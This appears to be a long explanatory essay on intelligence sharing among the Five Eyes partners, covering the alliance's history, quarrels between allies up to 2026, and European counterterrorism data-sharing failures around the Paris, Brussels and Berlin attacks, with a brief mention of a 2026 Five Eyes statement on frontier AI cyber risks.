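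NSA and GCHQ officers work side by side at several sites, whose names the committee had to leave out. It could name Pathfinder, a building at RAF Wyton in eastern England used by Defence Intelligence, the Ministry of Defence's intelligence organization. The British designed it from the start to have staff from all five countries on the same floor. When Defence Intelligence's imagery analysts at Wyton finish for the day, they can hand an urgent task to colleagues in Washington or St Louis. The task then passes to Canada and on to Australia and New Zealand, and the British analysts are back at work by the time it returns to Wyton.

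The members also divide up subjects, mostly by geography and existing expertise. The head of Defence Intelligence asked why he should put much effort into a subject that a partner already covered well, when he could phone his opposite number if he needed something on it by the next day. He also hoped that any future British satellites would add to what the group had instead of duplicating American ones.

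The partners pool intelligence but remain subject to different laws. According to GCHQ, no partner may ask another to do something that would be unlawful for either of them, so a British official cannot use the NSA to get around a British warrant requirement.

We should treat some of this evidence with caution, because the witnesses ran the agencies that benefit from the arrangement and had good reason to praise it. They also admitted to some dependence, and that part of their evidence is easier to believe because it does them no particular credit.

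### Why nobody leaves

Either party to UKUSA can end it at any time simply by giving notice. The agreement has survived for 80 years for other reasons.

Leaving the Five Eyes is hard partly because the partners built much of their equipment together. For the main radio link between Washington and London in 1946, the US Navy lent the radio and terminal equipment, while the British Admiralty provided antennas, electricity and a building. Another link, called HYDRA, ran between London and Oshawa in Canada, and an American landline carried messages on from there to Washington. By 1956 the partners were using common cipher systems for their joint communications and had standardized the layout of intercepts and their names for foreign ciphers. A country that left would have to replace all this and retrain people who had never worked any other way.

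It would also discover how much work it had stopped doing itself. An agency that has relied on Australia to cover a subject for 20 years may have nobody left who knows that subject well. This dependence lowers P, the payoff when neither side shares, in the previous section's repeated game. If P for the allies falls from 1 to −2, the weight they must put on the future to keep sharing drops from 0.25 to about 0.14, so the partnership can survive even when its members think it might end soon.

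Britain depends especially heavily on the United States, which supplies about half of Defence Intelligence's source material. The director of GCHQ told the committee that if the Americans withdrew, every part of the agency's intelligence mission would suffer and some of it would have to stop. The head of SIS expected a "very, very serious blow" but hoped it would not be mortal. The committee had no doubt that Britain was the net beneficiary, and it urged ministers to keep enough independent capability to manage without the United States if necessary.

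In return for this access, the smaller members provide things the United States would find hard or expensive to replace. According to GCHQ, American officials particularly value its mathematicians and codebreakers, its work on cyber security and its access to internet traffic on fibre-optic cables and satellite links. Intelligence from GCHQ appears in almost every daily brief for the American president. The head of SIS said his service could still do some things the Americans sometimes found difficult, and could recruit agents whose intelligence they deeply valued.

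Canada is strong in cyber security, and Britain has adopted some Canadian methods of monitoring threats across government networks. SIS regards Australia's foreign intelligence service as one of the few allied services with global reach. The Australian service has helped SIS on at least one country where the British had no reporting of their own.

New Zealand supplies the least intelligence of the five members. GCHQ said the country was not a large contributor to the shared pool of signals intelligence but had some unique capabilities, which the committee could not describe. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, also values what New Zealand has learned about terrorists' use of the internet since the 2019 Christchurch attack.

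### Shared culture or American power?

The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament said the five countries share a language, history and values, and have similar legal systems. Someone who puts more weight on power would reply that the United States collects far more intelligence than anyone else, and that the other four stay close because they need it.

The second view does not easily explain New Zealand's membership. If the United States simply admitted whoever had most to offer, it is hard to see why New Zealand would be a member and Germany would not. The United States also had at least as much power in occupied Germany and Japan as in Britain, but it did not form the same kind of pool with either of them. If past help had decided membership, France and Poland would have had a strong claim. Before the war they gave Britain what they knew about the German Enigma cipher, and Iain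 Lobban, a former head of GCHQ, said that his agency could meet the German challenge only because of this.

Shared culture does not fully explain membership either. In the mid-1950s the Commonwealth also included India, which had many English-speaking officials and a legal system largely inherited from Britain, but the UKUSA partners did not treat it as a collaborating country. Britain agreed to ask for American views before starting communications intelligence arrangements with any Commonwealth country except Canada, Australia and New Zealand. One obvious explanation is that India refused to take sides in the Cold War. Another is that the three exempted countries had already worked with the British and Americans on signals intelligence during the Second World War.

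The texts support Walsh's claim that UKUSA was a hierarchy much more for the other three countries than for the United States and Britain. Nearly every obligation between Washington and London is mutual, down to the wording. But the directors of NSA and GCHQ decided which technical material was relevant to the other three countries' work, and those countries had to accept security regulations "unequivocally" before Britain would collaborate with them. Britain was also the partner that directed technical work in Melbourne.

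Shared culture and the Second World War probably decided which countries joined the Five Eyes, but access to the intelligence the United States collects now does more to keep them in. Cultural closeness may still make sharing easier, because analysts who speak the same language and work under similar laws need less explanation from one another. A new member could not acquire those advantages just by signing an agreement.

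### The outer circles, and why Japan is in one

American officials call the other four members "second parties" and everyone else "third parties". From the beginning, UKUSA required the United States and Britain to get each other's agreement before taking any action with a third party on communications intelligence, except as a special appendix allowed. Each also had to make the results available to the other.

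Third parties can get a great deal of intelligence, but usually in a more finished form. NATO, for example, collects little of its own and depends on what its members provide. Britain gives it assessments that every member is allowed to see, mostly as a by-product of work for British readers. One in 2020 covered Russia's ability to carry out a strategic nuclear strike. Britain also has close relationships with European services, including those of France and Germany, and SIS prefers to deal with them one at a time.

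Press reports about a sixth member usually mention Japan. It could in principle join if all five members agreed, but the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament saw little prospect of any expansion in the medium term. GCHQ called the barriers to joining the signals intelligence part of the alliance "formidable", and the committee thought that other countries might never reach the level of trust required. It redacted what witnesses said about Japan.

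Membership would give Japan access to intelligence that five countries have pooled for decades, so a single spy in Tokyo could damage all of them. The existing members would have to be satisfied with how Japan vets its staff and protects documents, and Japan would have to show them far more of its own methods than it does now. In return, the existing members would get intelligence that they can partly obtain already. For example, when the United States wants Japan's help with one ship, it can send Japan one sentence, as in the invented case of the freighter.

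The committee recommended a similar compromise, "Five Eyes-plus", in which the five work with other close allies on particular subjects when there is an operational benefit. Japan could join such a project without seeing the rest of the intelligence the five share. This arrangement suits the five, which is probably another reason they are not eager to admit new members.

### The June 2026 statement on AI

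The five can also speak publicly as a group. On 22 June 2026, the heads of their cyber security agencies issued a joint call to action on frontier AI, the most capable AI models. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) expected these models to exceed what industry was prepared for and to transform both cyber attack and defence within months rather than years.

The Five Eyes agencies addressed their warning about AI mainly to business leaders. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, the agencies said AI was enabling less skilled people to carry out cyberattacks and helping attackers exploit software flaws sooner after their discovery. They also said that AI could strengthen defences, and that companies that neglected cyber resilience would fall behind.

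New Zealand joined the other four countries in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), under the name of Catriona Robinson, who heads its National Cyber Security Centre. Its agreement could not be taken for granted. In 2021, according to press reports, New Zealand declined to join the other four in condemning China's treatment of the Uighurs, although the head of SIS said that the intelligence partnership carried on as before. The five presumably find it easier to agree on a technical danger to all of them than on what to say about China.

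When all five partners sign an assessment, their agencies may well have relied on much of the same material, so their agreement does not amount to five independent assessments. The head of Defence Intelligence told the parliamentary committee that partners often interpret the same material differently and argue about their conclusions, which he saw as a protection against groupthink. Those arguments help correct a partner's misreading of the evidence, but not errors in the evidence they share.

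## Crises between intelligence allies

Since 1945, allies have often withheld intelligence from one another because of a leak or a war one of them opposed, or to change the other's policy. No member has left the Five Eyes over such a dispute. Most of these cuts in sharing affected only one subject or one kind of material.

### Cold War quarrels

In August 1946, five months after the UKUSA agreement, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which made it a crime to give nuclear weapons secrets to any foreign country. British scientists had helped build the first bombs, and Churchill and Roosevelt had agreed in 1944 to continue the partnership after the war, but few members of Congress knew that. The Act cut off technical knowledge rather than intelligence, and the two countries kept sharing signals intelligence.

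The United States and Britain resumed parts of their nuclear exchange in 1948 and 1954. Full cooperation on weapon design returned only with the Mutual Defence Agreement of July 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. The twelve-year exclusion cost Britain a great deal of money, but by the end Britain had weapons knowledge of its own to trade.

During the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain withheld information from the United States. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal Company in July. Five days later the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, told President Eisenhower in a message that Britain was determined to "break Nasser" and was making military plans. Eisenhower warned Eden to expect no American help. Britain and France then secretly planned an invasion with Israel.

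NSA's internal history *The Suez Crisis* (1988) is the best evidence of how the quarrel affected intelligence sharing. According to its foreword, American intelligence picked up important clues to the coming attack. The quarrel never seriously threatened the working relationship between the two countries' signals intelligence agencies, and the United States depended on Britain for something that censors have blacked out. NSA was judging its own work, but it barred foreigners from reading the history, so it was not trying to flatter the British. Britain halted the invasion in November, largely because the Americans refused to support the pound, and the two governments had mended relations by the following spring.

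In August 1973, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, ordered American agencies to stop passing intelligence to Britain. He was angry that Edward Heath's government was working out a joint European reply to his proposals for a new Atlantic declaration. The episode is poorly documented, and historians disagree about how much stopped and for how long. Most say that some material was briefly interrupted but that joint signals intelligence work largely continued.

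New Zealand lost access to most American intelligence for much longer. In February 1985 it turned away a US destroyer under its ban on nuclear-armed ships, because Washington would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States ended most military cooperation and stopped supplying most of its intelligence reports. Under the third-party rule, Britain and Australia could not simply pass on the American material. But New Zealand's signals intelligence agency kept working with the other four countries, and in 1989 it opened a satellite interception station at Waihopai. David Lange, the prime minister behind the ban, later wrote that he had not known how closely the agency was tied into the network. The United States gradually relaxed the restrictions, and according to an American diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks, intelligence sharing was fully restored in 2009, although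 New Zealand had never lifted its ban.

### When a secret gets out

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret files. The files exposed both American and British methods, but none of the Five Eyes is known to have stopped sharing intelligence as a result.

It emerged that Germany's foreign intelligence service had helped NSA monitor European officials. Just Security's *The Quiet Rebalance in Transatlantic Intelligence* describes how Berlin then temporarily halted certain internet surveillance that the service carried out at NSA's request, while parliament and lawyers reviewed it. When the work resumed, German oversight bodies wanted clearer limits and more formal requests from NSA, and both sides accepted tighter auditing.

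In May 2017, President Trump gave Israeli intelligence to Russian officials. American and Israeli intelligence officers reportedly had angry exchanges afterward. But The Daily Beast noted that Israel did not complain in public, and its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told reporters that cooperation was terrific.

On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and details that British investigators had shared with the Americans soon reached the press. Britain complained loudly, and the home secretary, Amber Rudd, said she had told the Americans this must not happen again. According to The Herald, NBC published more later the same day, including a claim that the bomber's relatives had warned the British security services about him. *The New York Times* then printed photographs of shrapnel, a possible detonator and the remains of the backpack, along with a plan of where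 the victims had died, as Verdict reported.

The Week's *Manchester attack* reports that the police investigating the case stopped sharing evidence with the Americans, whereas Verdict attributes the decision to the government. The dispute concerned only evidence about this attack. Police resumed sharing about a day later, after the Americans gave new assurances.

In April 2026, the United States protested after South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, publicly named Kusong as a suspected nuclear site in North Korea. The South Korean government said Chung had revealed nothing secret (Park and Park, *Seoul denies classified info leak*, 2026). The United States then restricted some satellite intelligence on North Korean technology but kept supplying data on missile launches, according to military officials cited in The Korea Times' *US partially limits intelligence sharing with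 S. Korea on N. Korea-related technology* (2026).

A week later, The Korea Times (2026) cited an unnamed government source as saying that South Korea's own satellites had prevented any disruption. Seoul would want North Korea to believe this whether or not it is true. Bernama reported that a South Korean vice foreign minister, when asked whether sharing was returning to normal, said only that both sides were making efforts.

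Britain withheld evidence for about a day after repeated leaks from a live murder investigation, while the United States kept its restrictions for at least a week over one minister's remark. The difference probably depended more on how long each country could wait than on how much damage the leaks did.

### Withholding to change an ally's policy

In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence and military aid to Ukraine, a few days after Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled on camera at the White House. Mike Waltz, then national security adviser, said Trump would consider resuming support if peace talks were arranged and some confidence-building measures were taken, according to Ukrinform's *UK to continue sharing intelligence with Ukraine*.

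Britain and France continued to share intelligence with Ukraine. A former British official said that Britain could not replace what the Americans provided, but could help Ukraine keep some early warning of attacks and some ability to strike deep inside Russia. France's armed forces minister expected the American decision to have a "significant operational impact". The United States resumed sharing on 11 March, about a week after it had stopped, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

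The suspension therefore got a quick result, at least from Ukraine. According to Just Security, Europeans concluded from it that Washington regards intelligence as a bargaining chip.

Tulsi Gabbard's July 2025 order limited what the United States shared with its allies about the Russia–Ukraine negotiations, but it came with no known demand. Unnamed officials told CBS News that the order also limited sharing among American agencies, as Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported. The administration may therefore have been trying to keep its negotiations secret from nearly everyone. It is unclear whether the order still applies.

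In early 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, was lobbying to expel Canada from the Five Eyes. Navarro called this "crazy stuff". According to GZERO Media's *Will the Five Eyes become Four Eyes?*, the newspaper's sources in the administration described the threat as a way to make Canada give in on trade, border security and defence spending. Expulsion may never have been a serious plan, and Canada is still a member.

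### What allies keep from Washington

In autumn 2025, some partners began to withhold intelligence from the United States because of how US forces might use it. Those forces were destroying boats they accused of carrying drugs, mainly in the Caribbean, and killing the people on board. A report of a boat's position might previously have led to an arrest, but it could now help US forces kill the crew.

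The Dutch spoke publicly, though in more general terms. In October, the head of military intelligence said he was concerned that the United States might use shared intelligence to violate human rights, according to the Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* (2026).

The British limit became public in November, when anonymous sources said Britain had stopped supplying intelligence on suspected drug boats. They said officials feared criminal liability for strikes they believed were illegal, according to Vinjamuri's *Why Is the UK Distancing Itself from the US?* By then the Americans had destroyed 20 boats. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the story false. The reported fear was reasonable, since legal scholars cited by Just Security warned that sharing intelligence that facilitates the strikes could itself be unlawful.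 Britain has not suggested that it stopped sharing maritime intelligence in general.

Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, publicly ordered his security forces to suspend intelligence sharing with American agencies while the strikes continued. Within days his ministers said that cooperation against trafficking would go on, as long as nobody used Colombian information for the strikes. The Atlantic Council says Canada may also have adjusted what it shares about the boats.

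Australia tried to make a similar distinction in the Iran war of 2026. It sent an E-7A Wedgetail, an aircraft that watches a large area by radar, to the United Arab Emirates. Defence Minister Richard Marles conceded that the plane was feeding intelligence to the United States and Israel, according to The Nightly's *Defence Minister concedes Australian surveillance plane is feeding intelligence to US*. In April, the chief of the defence force, Admiral David Johnston, said that the crew were filtering what they collected so that the Americans could not use it for offensive purposes, according to Def-Geopolitics' *Australian spy plane operators in Middle East not sharing intel with US* (2026). In the Australian Department of Defence's official transcript, *Doorstop, Melbourne* (2026), a journalist asks Marles whether he is confident that the Americans won't use the plane's intelligence to support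 troops in Iran. He answers only that Australia is providing defensive support to the Emirates and other Gulf countries.

Both men may have been telling the truth. But a radar track that helps an American ship shoot down a drone may also show roughly where the Iranians launched it. Once the Americans have the track, Australia can only ask them not to bomb the launch site.

### Britain and the United States in 2026

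The United States and Israel attacked Iran in early 2026, apparently without warning NATO, Gulf or Asian allies. This resembled Suez, except that this time the Americans surprised their partners. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, kept the country out of the first strikes and told Parliament that British action needed a lawful basis and a proper plan. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that British forces did shoot down drones over Jordan and Iraq.

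The most careful report of what followed is the Financial Times article *Cracks appear in US-UK security co-operation after Trump-Starmer tensions*. One anonymous person said that British departments increasingly asked seconded American officials to leave meetings when sensitive information came up, and that Britain was taking longer to approve American flights from its bases. A British government spokesperson, speaking on the record, described "deep co-operation", including American use of British bases. A Pentagon official said the relationship had remained strong during the war. Peter Ricketts, a former British national security adviser, said that trust between politicians had been damaged, but that intelligence exchange seemed to be continuing "pretty much as before".

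These accounts are compatible. Nothing the anonymous person described involved signals intelligence, and the computers at a joint listening station can go on exchanging intercepts even when somebody leaves a meeting in London.

AlterNet's April report *UK security officials withhold intel from US as Trump trashes allies*, a summary of an article in *The i Paper*, opens with the more dramatic claim that Britain had reportedly ended its intelligence-sharing agreement with the United States. The officials it quotes do not go that far. One said Britain "cannot trust" the United States for the time being, and another called the British decision "tit for tat". John Foreman, a former British defence attaché in Moscow who spoke under his own name, thought restrictions might be necessary but would be difficult because the two countries share so much.

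A complete halt is very unlikely to have happened. Five months later, in September 2026, the head of MI6 (also called SIS) was looking for new partners to reduce Britain's dependence on American data, according to Intelligence Online's *Blaise Metreweli, prospectrice éperdue d'alliances de renseignement face à l'instabilité américaine* (2026). Britain would have had little reason to worry about that dependence if the data had already stopped.

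### What survives a quarrel

Allies seem to keep pooling signals intelligence even after they stop exchanging political information. The pooling continued during the Suez crisis and New Zealand's long exclusion, and there is no good public evidence that the Iran war interrupted it.

One reason is that the partners' staff and equipment are hard to separate. SIDtoday describes NSA and GCHQ staff working together at Menwith Hill and Bude in England and at Fort Meade and Denver in the United States, and serving with each other's teams in Iraq and Afghanistan. By contrast, a government that wants to hide a plan from an ally can stop talking about it.

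Political information is also more likely to concern the quarrel itself. Eden could hardly keep Eisenhower informed about an invasion Eisenhower had warned him against. But in the same weeks both men wanted to know what the Soviet Union would do, and most of the intercepts their countries pooled dealt with such subjects.

The pattern may look stronger than it is, because newspapers soon report politicians' slights to one another, while a cut in one stream of intercepts could stay secret for decades. Technical intelligence sharing also has no special protection when one country supplies most of the intelligence. The United States could cut off Ukraine almost immediately because its own agencies could keep working without Ukraine's help.

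### Whom dependence restrains

Dependence limits how the weaker partner retaliates much more than it limits the partner's policies. The allies that withheld intelligence from Washington in 2025 generally did so on only one subject and gave a legal reason, and Israel accepted a serious breach without complaining publicly. But New Zealand kept its nuclear ban through more than twenty years of restrictions, and Britain stayed out of the first strikes on Iran although American intelligence supports nearly everything GCHQ does.

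The stronger partner avoids cutting off intelligence when it would also lose something immediately. At Suez, American dependence on Britain gave the NSA a reason to keep the exchange going. RUSI's *After Ukraine, could Trump stop sharing intelligence with Britain too?* (2025) quotes the argument that the United States collects so much raw data that it needs other countries to process some of it. Israel has a different kind of leverage over Washington because it can report on Iranian plans that the Americans cannot see for themselves, and officials would take a risk by ignoring its warnings even if they could not confirm them. *US could not verify Israeli warnings of Iran plots against Trump* (Banco, 2026) cites one current and two former officials who said that American intelligence could not independently confirm several of these warnings.

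However, dependence on partners can restrain leaders only if they believe it exists. Mark Dubowitz, who runs a Washington think tank, has argued that the other four members of the Five Eyes provide diminishing value and that the United States should build its alliance around countries such as Israel, Poland, Ukraine and Japan. The Washington Examiner's *Trashing the Five Eyes alliance would be very foolish* disputes this. If a president agreed with Dubowitz, the value of British codebreaking would protect Britain only after the United States had tried to do without it.

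Using an ally's dependence against it also tends to reduce that dependence. Britain built its own bomb after 1946, and South Korea already has satellites it can point at Kusong. Such alternatives cost a lot and take years to build, so the threat of a cut-off may work very well the first time but less well ten years later.

### Routine friction or a lasting loss of trust?

People who see the disputes of 2025 and 2026 as routine can point to a long record of recovery. Europeans limited cooperation with Washington over Iraq, secret CIA prisons and drone strikes, and the relationships survived. Simon McDonald, a former head of the British Foreign Office, told the *Financial Times* that the American invasion of Grenada in 1983 and the bombing of Libya in 1986 were controversial in Britain but did little lasting harm. Tammer (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury*, quotes a report that still calls British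 and American defence and intelligence ties "extremely close". On this view, partners who disagree about one subject keep it separate and continue to cooperate on everything else.

Britain also expects its ties with Israel to survive a dispute. After Britain announced sanctions over the West Bank in September 2026, the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said he was confident security cooperation would continue and stressed that the two countries would work together against Iran, according to The National's *UK confident Israel intelligence sharing to continue despite 'damaging' sanctions backlash* (2026). Miliband could hardly have said anything else in public, but the two countries do share an interest in countering Iran.

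Others think that the allies are losing trust in the American government itself. Larres's *Western intelligence cooperation is in crisis* attributes a "deep crisis" to Trump's erratic policies and growing mistrust. Matthew Savill of RUSI, a British defence think tank, says in its *The Rest is Classified* (2026) that Britain and the United States have always disagreed about policy, but that conflict between an American government and its own intelligence agencies is new. If so, Grenada is a poor guide to the present, because a British officer in 1983 could assume that American colleagues would protect a secret whatever the president thought of Margaret Thatcher. Savill has also argued that the removal of many American intelligence leaders makes the United States a less reliable partner.

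Just Security sets out the different predictions that follow from the two views. If trust is really declining, partners that now share intelligence by default will start to withhold it unless they are sure that sharing is safe. They will post fewer liaison officers, require more legal approvals and use American reports to fill gaps in their own assessments rather than as the basis for them. Outsiders would see very little of this, but people in Washington would notice that some European warnings came late or never arrived.

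American secondees leaving British meetings would fit that description, but the claim rests on one anonymous source, and Ricketts pointed out that both countries have always held some discussions in private. The search for alternatives is better evidence, because governments do not usually spend money on alternatives to a partner they expect to be reliable again in two years. Besides MI6's search for partners, the European Commission is planning a unit to combine intelligence that EU institutions and member states already hold. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes a general trend among allies towards greater autonomy.

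Even this evidence is ambiguous, because the Commission's plan predates the boat strikes and was prompted in large part by fear of Russia, and because the United States has itself urged allies to spend more on intelligence. The most likely outcome is probably that the Five Eyes will keep pooling signals intelligence while its members, and European allies even more so, become slower to share anything that could involve them in an American military operation. A change of president might restore some of the old habits, but Britain and the others would probably keep whatever they had built in the meantime.

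## Counterterrorism data sharing among European states after 2015

By 2015, the 26 European countries in the Schengen area had given up routine passport checks at the borders between them. A suspect could drive from Paris to Brussels in about three hours without showing anyone a document, so police in each country depended on the others to tell them whom to look for. The countries were friendly, but they lacked the dominant state that Walsh's theory of hierarchy would require to supervise them.

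Before each of three Islamic State attacks in Europe, at least one government had information about an attacker that might have helped another government stop him. The group's men killed 130 people in Paris on 13 November 2015 and 32 in Brussels on 22 March 2016. On 19 December 2016, a follower drove a lorry into a Berlin Christmas market, killing 12 people and fatally injuring another.

### Two police databases and a club of intelligence services

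The Schengen Information System is a shared database of wanted people and objects. A country can enter an alert asking the others to arrest someone, refuse them entry or locate them as a witness. It can also ask for a discreet check, in which police note where the person is going, with whom and in what vehicle, without revealing that anyone is interested. In 2016 police in 29 countries could search the system from about half a million terminals.

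Fenech and Pietrasanta (2016), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête*, the report of a French parliamentary inquiry into the Paris attacks, describe what happens when a police officer checks a name:

1. The officer searches the national database, which also covers the Schengen alerts. Many officers don't know this.
2. If there is a match, the officer sees a short standard instruction and calls the national SIRENE bureau, which handles such matches.
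3. The bureau sends a form to its counterpart in the country that entered the alert.
4. That bureau contacts the investigators who asked for it.

Jean-Jacques Colombi, whose division ran the French bureau, told the inquiry that the system was the "Rolls Royce" of international cooperation.

Europol, the European Union's police agency, has its own databases. Police use the Europol Information System to check whether another country has a record of a suspect, and Europol's analysts use Focal Point Travellers to study people who went to fight in Syria and Iraq. Europol depends on national governments to supply the data for both.

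Intelligence services mostly use a different channel, the Counter Terrorism Group, which consists of the security services of the EU countries, Norway and Switzerland. Britain's service remained a member after Britain left the EU. The group is outside the EU's structures, so EU institutions do not supervise it. Patrick Calvar, then head of French domestic intelligence, told the French inquiry that members exchanged all names in real time and could run joint operations. Outsiders cannot check this claim, and he made it six months after an attack that his service had failed to prevent.

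### Salah Abdeslam, stopped and released

At 4:12 on the morning after the Paris attacks, investigators established that a car the attackers had left outside the Bataclan concert hall had been rented near Brussels. At 9:10, gendarmes near Cambrai stopped three men heading for Belgium in another car. One was Salah Abdeslam. He had rented the car left at the Bataclan, but nobody had yet told the gendarmes or the Paris prosecutor.

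Abdeslam gave his real identity papers, and the gendarmes found a Belgian alert from February 2015 asking for a discreet check. One of them called the French SIRENE bureau, which told him to collect the usual details and call back. He did so at 9:40, and the gendarmes let the car go. Four minutes later the bureau sent its form to Belgium and asked why Abdeslam was under surveillance. At about 10:45 the Belgian bureau called to say that he was a radical who had wanted to fight in Syria. The Paris prosecutor learned about the rented car at 13:50. Belgian police found Abdeslam four months later, on 18 March 2016, and other members of his network bombed Brussels on 22 March.

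Fenech and Pietrasanta criticize Belgium for entering the alert under paragraph 2 of the relevant article, which covers crime and public safety, instead of paragraph 3, which covers state security. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because a gendarme could not have told from the paragraph number how dangerous Abdeslam was. Colombi's deputy, Alexandre Pichon, testified that alerts under either paragraph could concern terrorism. The difference was that criminal investigators generally used paragraph 2 and intelligence services used paragraph 3.

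*Attentats terroristes* (2018), the Chambre des représentants de Belgique's summary of the Belgian parliament's own inquiry, concludes that Belgium followed all the rules and that its police reacted quickly to the French message. That may well be true, but the rules allowed Belgium to request a check on a suspected jihadist without telling the officer who carried it out what the man was suspected of.

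If the word "terrorism" had appeared in the alert, the gendarmes would probably have tried to hold Abdeslam until Belgium called back, which took another 65 minutes. Whether they had legal grounds to do so is less certain, because Belgium had asked them to observe him, not arrest him.

The Belgian inquiry also examined the police file on Abdeslam and his brother Brahim, who blew himself up in Paris, and concluded that the federal police had too few people to investigate terrorism properly. Detectives in Brussels kept a list of "red files" that they had no time to open. More detectives might have exposed the brothers months before the morning when a clearer alert would have helped the French.

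### Ibrahim El Bakraoui, deported to the wrong country

In 2010 a Belgian court sentenced Ibrahim El Bakraoui to ten years in prison for armed robbery and seriously wounding a police officer. He was on parole when Turkish police caught him near the Syrian border on 11 June 2015. They suspected he was trying to join the fighting and told Belgium. According to SBS's *Belgian minister blames police for blunder*, Belgian officials answered that he was a criminal but not a militant and asked for more information.

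On 14 July, Turkey put El Bakraoui on a plane to Amsterdam. The Belgian foreign minister, Didier Reynders, said that Turkey had announced the deportation that day without giving a reason (Euronews, 2016). The Belgian inquiry found that El Bakraoui had landed before the notice arrived. In *Written question No. 705 to the Committee of Ministers*, the Dutch politician Omtzigt (2016) complained that Turkey had told the Dutch only by electronic message while the deportation was under way. Dutch police had no Belgian request to arrest El Bakraoui, so he walked out of the airport. Eight months later he blew himself up at Brussels Airport.

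The Belgian government was also slow to pass the message on internally. Turkey treated deportations as a consular matter and dealt with the embassy in Ankara, while Belgium's police liaison officer worked in Istanbul. According to the interior minister, Jan Jambon, the officer did not tell the police in Belgium until 20 July.

Jambon blamed the officer, but an inquiry by the Belgian Chamber of Representatives largely cleared him. It placed more blame on the federal police's central terrorism unit, which had not been vigilant enough. The unit had been losing staff while receiving more reports, and the inquiry described it as in an existential crisis. Someone in the unit should have taken an interest in a parole violator found at the Syrian border, even if Turkey's message was incomplete.

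Names caused confusion even after the bombings. Reuters reported, citing two Turkish officials, that Turkey had deported El Bakraoui twice. A more senior official denied this in Daily Sabah's *Brussels attacks suspect Ibrahim El Bakraoui was not deported twice* (2016). He said that another Belgian with the same name, a child born in 2006 with a different passport number, had entered Turkey that July. If so, someone had confused El Bakraoui with the child.

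France had already learned to handle Turkish deportations better. In September 2014, three French suspects deported from Turkey landed in Marseille while police waited for them in Paris. Bernard Cazeneuve, the interior minister, then negotiated an informal protocol with Turkey. If Turkish police caught someone on a French list, they would hold the person briefly while France assessed the threat and arranged to take charge of them on arrival. By mid-2016 Turkey had sent back 137 French jihadists under the protocol, according to Fenech and Pietrasanta. Belgium had no arrangement that worked as well, so Turkish deportations still endangered all the Schengen countries, even though France had solved most of the problem for its own citizens.

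### Anis Amri, known to almost everyone

German police knew a lot about Anis Amri, the Tunisian who attacked the Berlin market. He had reached Italy by boat in 2011 and spent about four years in prison there, mainly for setting fire to a migrant centre. In 2015 Italy tried to deport him, but Tunisia did not provide the papers in time, so Italy released him and ordered him to leave. Italian officials later said they had entered his details in the Schengen Information System.

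In July 2015 Anis Amri registered in Germany as "Anis Amir", one of about 14 identities he used there. German offices were overwhelmed with asylum seekers that year and often could not compare fingerprints with one another. The Schengen Information System contained 90,000 sets of fingerprints in 2016, but police could use them only to confirm an identity, not to search for a person whose real name they didn't know.

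Even so, the police in North Rhine-Westphalia worked out who Amri was. An informant told them that he was talking about an attack, and in February 2016 they classified him as dangerous. The Berlin police watched him until June and tapped his phone until September, but heard mostly about drug dealing. Morocco then warned Germany about him at least twice. Officials from federal and state agencies discussed him repeatedly at their joint counterterrorism centre, the last time in early November, and concluded that an attack was unlikely.

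Germany could not deport him either. It rejected his asylum claim in mid-2016, but the Tunisian consulate denied that he was Tunisian, and German officials were slow to send the palm prints it requested. In October the Tunisian police confirmed his identity through Interpol. The travel papers reached Germany on 21 December, two days after the attack.

Bruno Jost, a former federal prosecutor who investigated the case for the Berlin government, concluded in 2017 that police could probably have had Amri arrested for drug dealing. The German parliament's inquiry, which ended in 2021, blamed individual misjudgements and the way the agencies divided their work. The attack is hard to blame mainly on a lack of sharing between countries, because by autumn 2016 the officials deciding about Amri had most of the important information and misread it.

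Amri then travelled through the Netherlands, Belgium and France to Italy, while police all over Europe looked for him. Two Italian officers stopped him near Milan on 23 December for a routine check, without knowing who he was. He shot at them and they killed him.

### How much was unwillingness?

The Europol figures are the best evidence that governments were holding back. These are the numbers in Fenech and Pietrasanta:

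| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign fighters whom EU states had entered in the Europol Information System | 18 (2014) | 1,473 (end of January 2016) |
| Terrorism cases in the same system | 3,732 (September 2015) | over 7,700 (mid-2016) |
| People in Focal Point Travellers | 3,600 (early 2015) | 18,572 (early 2016) |
| EU states connected to the counterterrorism part of Europol's secure messaging network | 15 (early December 2015) | 25 (mid-2016) |

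Five countries supplied over 90% of the 2015 contributions to Focal Point Travellers on confirmed foreign fighters. Part of the reason is that countries whose citizens had not gone to Syria had nobody to enter. But the inquiry lists ten European countries from which more than 3,800 people had gone, and the number of fighters did not multiply in the few months after the Paris attacks. Governments already had many of these names and began to enter them after the attacks, which killed 130 people.

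Four men who were meant to attack the Stade de France in Paris landed on the Greek island of Leros on 3 October 2015, posing as refugees. Greek officials spotted two of the false passports and jailed those men for a few weeks, but the other two travelled on to Paris and blew themselves up. In December, after Austrian police had arrested the two who had been jailed, a foreign intelligence service sent Greece a photograph of all four together that must have been taken in Syria or Iraq. The French inquiry argues that Greece could have stopped the whole group if it had received the photograph earlier. That is true only if the foreign service knew who the men were before the attacks, which nobody has shown.

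The Chambre des représentants de Belgique found that Belgium was among the most active countries in sharing through Europol and Interpol, so unwillingness does not explain the Belgian failures very well. The country's worst problems were at home, where agencies kept separate databases and had no habit of sharing. Some had too little information, while others received so much unfiltered material that they could not use it. The Brussels Times' *More cooperation key in investigation of terrorist attacks in Brussels* quotes Patrick Dewael, who chaired the inquiry, as saying the services had worked day and night "but separately".

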